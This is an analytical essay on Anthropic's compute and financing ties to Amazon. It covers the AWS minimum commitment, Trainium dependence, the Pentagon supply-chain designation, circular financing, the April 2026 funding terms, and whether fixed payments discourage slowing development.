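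A price increase may be a more realistic danger than withdrawal. Anthropic's $110 billion minimum is set in dollars, so if AWS raised its prices, Anthropic would reach the minimum sooner and get less computing for the money. Its protection against this depends on price terms that the companies have not published.

Anthropic relies on Amazon for some of its sales. It said in April that over 100,000 customers run Claude on Amazon's Bedrock service, and Rijo reports that Anthropic pays fees to cloud companies on nearly half of its sales. That share covers Amazon, Google and Microsoft together, so Amazon's part is smaller by an unknown amount. Customers can buy Claude from all three, but a bank that keeps its data and security controls at AWS won't readily move to Google for one model. If Amazon stopped selling Claude, Anthropic would probably lose some of these customers to other models on Bedrock.

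Anthropic has been making its sales through AWS less dependent on Bedrock. In the April announcement, it introduced Claude Platform on AWS, which gives customers Anthropic's own service through their existing AWS account and bill. In the S-1, Anthropic describes contracting directly with customers who come through cloud companies and paying those companies a fee. If Anthropic had to move these customers, it would at least know who they were and have a contract with them. It still needs chips inside AWS, mostly Trainium, to serve customers who want their data to stay there, so it has a reason to maintain its Trainium code even if it trains its models elsewhere.

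The premises therefore support the conclusion that Anthropic depends on Trainium in the short term, but not that it is locked in. Anthropic could move away over several years as other suppliers delivered their chips, though it might have to pay Amazon for capacity it no longer wanted. Leaving within a few months would mean buying expensive replacements or turning customers away. Amazon cannot necessarily dictate terms in the meantime, because it would also lose a great deal in a break. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitment makes up about 19% of the roughly $578 billion of future business that AWS has under contract.

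### The Pentagon designation

In early 2026 the U.S. government nearly tested Anthropic's dependence on Amazon's chips. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the decision in February, he wrote that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic.

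Taken literally, this would have barred Amazon from renting Anthropic any chips, because AWS sells cloud services to the Pentagon. Anthropic replied that Hegseth had no legal power to go that far, and that the designation could restrict only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. On that reading, a contractor that couldn't use Claude in its military work could still sell Anthropic computing.

Amazon acted as though the narrower reading was right. It signed the ten-year agreement in April and invested another $5 billion while the designation was in force. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* reported that Anthropic was barred from Defense Department contracts at the time and was contesting the designation in court. Amazon has valuable military contracts of its own, so its lawyers presumably examined the question carefully before it signed.

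The designation remained in force after the early uncertainty about its scope had ended. A federal appeals court upheld it in September, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a court in California had found a parallel designation under a different law unconstitutional. Google still raised its commitment with Anthropic in the weeks after the appeals ruling, so it evidently didn't think the ruling prevented it from supplying computing either.

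Anthropic therefore lost military sales because of the designation but, as far as the public record shows, no AWS capacity. Some risk remains, and *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists the Pentagon among the dangers Anthropic described to investors. If the government ever enforced a ban as broad as Hegseth's, running Claude on four kinds of chip would help very little, because Google, Microsoft and SpaceX also sell to the military and would have to stop supplying Anthropic along with Amazon.

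## What the terms encourage each company to do

Amazon's deals with Anthropic created strong incentives for both companies but gave Amazon little formal say in Anthropic's decisions.

Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no vote. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board, and a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The unpublished commercial agreement could still give Amazon a say in narrower questions, such as when new capacity goes into service.

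### Amazon's four roles

Rijo lists Amazon as an investor in Anthropic, a supplier, a sales channel and a competitor. Each role rewards something different.

| Role | How Amazon gains | What this favors |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | Its shares and notes rise with Anthropic's value | Anthropic's growth on any chip and through any cloud |
| Supplier | Anthropic pays AWS for computing | As much of Anthropic's work as possible at AWS |
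| Sales channel | AWS earns fees on sales of Claude | Sales through AWS rather than Google, Microsoft or Anthropic itself |
| Competitor | Customers pay for Amazon's own models | Customers choosing those models over Claude |

Amazon's investment in Anthropic is now the largest of these interests by value. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the stake was worth about $74 billion on paper at the end of March 2026. Six months later Amazon valued it at $238.7 billion, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). By then Amazon had invested about $18 billion.

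These gains are large enough to distort Amazon's results. In the first quarter, they accounted for $16.8 billion, or about 42%, of its pre-tax income, although Amazon received no cash from them. The valuations are also uncertain. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon valued its Anthropic notes $15.7 billion higher than Anthropic did on the same day.

If Amazon's stake in Anthropic lost 10% of its value, Amazon would have a paper loss of about $24 billion. That is more than two years of Anthropic's minimum payments to AWS, and AWS has to cover its costs out of those payments. Amazon therefore has a strong reason to want Anthropic to do well, even when it does so using Google's chips.

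Amazon's interest as a supplier can still outweigh its interest as an investor in a particular case. Suppose Anthropic is already spending more than its minimum and moves $1 billion of yearly work from AWS to Google, which charges $800 million for it, saving Anthropic $200 million a year. If Amazon's claim on Anthropic is 23.6%, counting its unconverted notes, its share of the saving is about $47 million. If AWS would have made a 30% profit on the work, Amazon loses $300 million, so it would rather keep the work.

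When AWS has more customers than chips, it loses almost nothing if Anthropic moves work elsewhere, because it can rent the freed capacity to someone else. This seems to be the situation in late 2026. Amazon's Andy Jassy said AWS was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that "customers are gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Amazon has little reason to resent Anthropic's contracts with Google while the shortage lasts, but if AWS ever has idle Trainium chips, it will have much more reason to press Anthropic to use them.

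Amazon also needs Anthropic to show that Trainium works. A company considering an unfamiliar chip wants to know whether anyone has run a leading model on it, and for years Anthropic was the main example Amazon could offer. In Amazon's April 2026 announcement of the new agreement, Jassy said that Anthropic's commitment to Trainium "reflects the progress we've made together on custom silicon". By the second quarter, Amazon was reporting more than $25 billion in annualized revenue from its chips business.

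Anthropic's use of Trainium is likely to become more valuable to Amazon as an example for other buyers. Amazon plans to offer the chips outside AWS by the end of 2027, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese-language account of Amazon's October earnings call. Buyers would then have to run the chips in their own data centers, so they would probably want even more evidence that others had managed it. If Anthropic publicly abandoned Trainium, Amazon could lose far more than Anthropic's payments. This gives Amazon a reason to fix Anthropic's problems quickly and to be careful about raising its prices.

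### OpenAI as a second customer

In early 2026 Amazon became less dependent on Anthropic as a showcase customer for its chips. It bought $15 billion of preferred stock in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, and agreed to buy $35 billion more. Amazon's first-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026) describes the terms. Amazon must complete the second purchase if OpenAI meets certain milestones or goes public in the United States, but the obligation lapses at the end of 2028. OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion commitment to AWS. The $138 billion total is larger than Anthropic's minimum commitment, and the arrangement includes the use of Amazon's chips.

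Amazon now cites both companies when it promotes Trainium, calling them "the two leading AI labs in the world". Anthropic's departure would still hurt Amazon, but Anthropic has less bargaining power now that Amazon has another famous customer to cite.

OpenAI also benefits from some of Anthropic's engineering work, because Annapurna Labs can use Anthropic's suggestions for the next Trainium in chips that OpenAI rents. Anthropic still has a reason to help, since it has to spend $110 billion at AWS and a better chip could give it more computing for the money. But it has less reason to share an idea that would help OpenAI just as much.

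Amazon can also be fairly neutral about which model its cloud customers choose, while Anthropic can't. Amazon and OpenAI have agreed to offer certain services using OpenAI's models on AWS. Jassy expects six to eight comparable frontier models within two or three years, and he presents Bedrock as the place where companies use several of them together. If a bank replaces Claude with an OpenAI model on AWS, Anthropic loses the business but Amazon keeps the customer. Amazon's stake in Anthropic may lose value, but its stake in OpenAI may gain.

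Amazon's own models create another conflict, because Amazon does not have to share the revenue with an outside developer when customers choose them. When chips are scarce, Amazon must also decide how many to reserve for its own models and how many to rent out. Its contracts with Anthropic presumably limit that choice, but the companies have not published the relevant terms.

### Circular financing

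In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppose Amazon pays $5 billion for new Anthropic shares and Anthropic spends it all at AWS. AWS reports $5 billion in sales and, if the computing costs $3.5 billion to provide, a profit of $1.5 billion. Amazon gets its $5 billion back, so the shares have cost it the $3.5 billion it spent on chips, power and buildings.

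The sales are real in the accounting sense, since AWS did the work. But nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything, so the sales are poor evidence of demand for AI. They would be better evidence if Anthropic used the computing to sell $8 billion of Claude, because outside customers would then be paying for it. Amazon's risks are also linked, because if Anthropic fails, Amazon loses both a customer and the value of its shares in Anthropic.

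Amazon doesn't publish Anthropic's AWS payments in its quarterly report, but the suspicion of circular financing can be tested against Anthropic's computing costs across all suppliers. By Zinner's reading of the S-1, those costs were roughly double Anthropic's revenue in the first six months of 2025. Revenue could cover at most about half of them, and investors' money had to cover the rest. Amazon was one of those investors, so the suspicion was reasonable then.

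A year later these costs were 55% of revenue, or about $9 billion out of $16.3 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 they were $9.9 billion, against revenue of $16.8 billion. Revenue from customers now covered the whole computing bill, including the part from AWS.

Anthropic's cash balance supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so on balance it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money since its founding. Amazon's investment can't have come back as AWS revenue on a large scale if most of investors' money is still in the bank. The investment may have helped less directly, though, because suppliers are more willing to sign long contracts with a company that has large reserves.

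AWS is also too large for Anthropic to account for most of its current sales. Amazon (2026) reported annualized AWS revenue of $184 billion for the third quarter. Anthropic's minimum commitment averages $11 billion a year, or 6% of that.

AWS has $578 billion of future business under contract. If that includes the full commitments from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies account for about 43% of it, and Amazon has invested in both. Investors who treat this backlog as proof of broad demand are relying heavily on two customers whose ability to pay depends on how well AI sells over the next decade.

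Anthropic's deal with Broadcom, a chip company, is a much purer case of circular financing than its deal with Amazon. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent. Rijo reports that Anthropic can never take this financing as cash, and that the notes usually carry 9% interest. Amazon pays cash for Anthropic's notes and shares, and neither Amazon nor Anthropic has disclosed a requirement that Anthropic spend that cash at AWS.

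### The April 2026 financing

Amazon bought $5 billion of Anthropic's nonvoting preferred stock when the companies announced their ten-year agreement in April 2026. It also agreed to make up to $20 billion more available in steps. According to Zinner, each step is $5 billion.

None of the $20 billion was available at the start, and accounts differ on what releases it. Amazon's announcement tied the money to "certain commercial milestones" without naming the company that had to meet them. Zinner, working from the S-1, wrote that the money becomes available as Anthropic meets milestones for compute capacity. That would pressure Anthropic to expand its computing to get the money.

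In its quarterly report, however, Amazon wrote that it makes money available "as we reach certain delivery milestones of compute capacity". "We" here means Amazon, and Cape Fear Advisors read the passage the same way. Amazon's version is the one to trust because Amazon is a party to the contract. Amazon has to deliver the capacity, and Anthropic can then choose whether to draw the money.

This doesn't put much pressure on Amazon either. If it delivers late, it doesn't have to provide that part of the financing yet, which could be a relief. D'Innocenzio reported that Amazon spent $42.4 billion more cash than it generated over the year to September. A delay would leave Anthropic short of both capacity and funding. Amazon's reasons to deliver on time are instead the payments for computing, the gain in its stake when Anthropic grows, and any penalties in the unpublished contract.

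The steps make more sense as a way to time funding to Anthropic's bills. As Sean points out, Anthropic starts paying its cloud suppliers only as they deliver capacity. Under the April terms, when Anthropic receives a large new block of Trainium chips, its bill rises and it gains access to more cash at about the same time. The size of the block that releases $5 billion is not public.

By the October S-1, the remaining sum was $15 billion. Amazon also had an option to buy up to $5 billion of stock in a later funding round, and anything it bought that way would reduce the $20 billion. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* reports that Amazon invested $10 billion in the second quarter, twice the April purchase. The sum most likely fell because Amazon used the option in full, not because Anthropic had drawn $5 billion.

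The arrangement expires around May 2029, 30 months after Anthropic's public offering. Until then, Anthropic can issue common stock in exchange for any cash it draws, or interest-free notes where new shares would take Amazon over its ownership cap. Anthropic may not want Amazon's cash, since it has already raised money from the public.

Google's financing puts more direct pressure on Anthropic. Anthropic can request up to $20 billion from Google through December 2030. The conditions include targets for Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer the funding if Anthropic misses them. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets.

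### Whether fixed payments make it harder to slow down

Anthropic describes itself as committed to developing AI safely, which could one day mean delaying a model or training more slowly than it could. The argument that its computing contracts make this harder has four premises:

1. Anthropic has promised its suppliers fixed sums for years, whether or not it uses the capacity.
2. It has to earn most of that money by selling access to its models.
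3. If it slowed down while rivals didn't, it would lose sales, and its fixed payments would stay the same.
4. People who run a company are less likely to choose something when it costs more.

The conclusion is that the contracts make Anthropic less likely to slow down, even if nobody intended this.

Fixed payments make slowing down more expensive for Anthropic, but only by the price of the computing it would no longer need. Anthropic owes the payments whether it slows down or not, so most of that money is not a cost of slowing down. Suppose a company slows down for a month, loses $1 billion in sales and needs $600 million less computing. If it pays only for the computing it uses, slowing down costs it $400 million. If its payments are fixed, slowing down costs it the full $1 billion, because it still pays for the $600 million of computing it doesn't need.

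For Amazon's contract alone, this addition is small. The minimum averages about $0.9 billion a month, so if Anthropic stopped using AWS entirely for three months, it would pay about $2.75 billion for services it didn't use. That figure may be too high because the published minimum is a total over ten years, so Anthropic could make up the spending later unless the contract also has yearly minimums.

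Delaying a training run also wouldn't leave the chips idle. Most of Anthropic's Trainium capacity can serve customers as well as train models, and in April the company said that growth had hurt Claude's reliability at peak hours. Anthropic could use the freed chips to answer more questions from paying customers. It could also stop renting some of the expensive short-term capacity on which it spent $5 billion in the third quarter, so slowing down might save money at first.

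This only works while customers still want the existing models. After a year or two without a better one, many would have moved to a competitor, leaving Anthropic with spare chips and less revenue. It could use the chips for safety research, which would be a good use but bring in little money. A long slowdown is therefore much harder to afford than a short one.

Anthropic also has cash reserves, including the money from its public offering, that would cover its computing costs for more than five years at the third-quarter pace, even with no revenue. Those costs will rise, however, as suppliers deliver more capacity. With these reserves, Anthropic can afford a pause of several months but not a permanent loss of customers.

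Amazon has no votes, so it cannot order Anthropic to release a model. The trust's directors and the founders would make that decision, and as a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance profit against its stated purpose and the interests of people it affects. But the directors would still have to pay the company's bills, and a supplier can make a decision expensive for them without having any votes.

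The April financing doesn't add much to this pressure. As Amazon describes the terms, a slowdown would not block Anthropic's access to the money, because the milestones depend on what Amazon delivers. Anthropic could lose access to Google's money, however, if a slowdown reduced sales enough that it missed Google's revenue targets.

Competition probably gives Anthropic a stronger reason not to slow frontier development than its obligations to Amazon do. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as a statement that Anthropic will not slow development on its own, and that most measures to slow it would have to apply across the industry. In his reading, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Both concerns would remain without the Amazon contract. The contract is a small part of what Anthropic owes its suppliers, and it adds a modest cost to slowing down, which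 Anthropic already had strong commercial reasons to avoid.

### What competition reviews could cover

Newsquawk, a market news service, says nonvoting stock has historically kept investments like Amazon's outside formal merger review, though they have still drawn antitrust attention in several jurisdictions. This is a general remark, not a legal finding about Amazon. It points to a difficulty for regulators, because merger review looks mainly at control, and most of the pressure between Amazon and Anthropic comes from contracts.

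The UK Competition and Markets Authority issued a decision on Amazon and Anthropic in 2024, and US Federal Trade Commission staff published a report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers in January 2025. Both came before the 2026 agreements, so neither covers Anthropic's $110 billion minimum, the financing that depends on how much capacity Amazon delivers, or Amazon's decision to invest in OpenAI as well.
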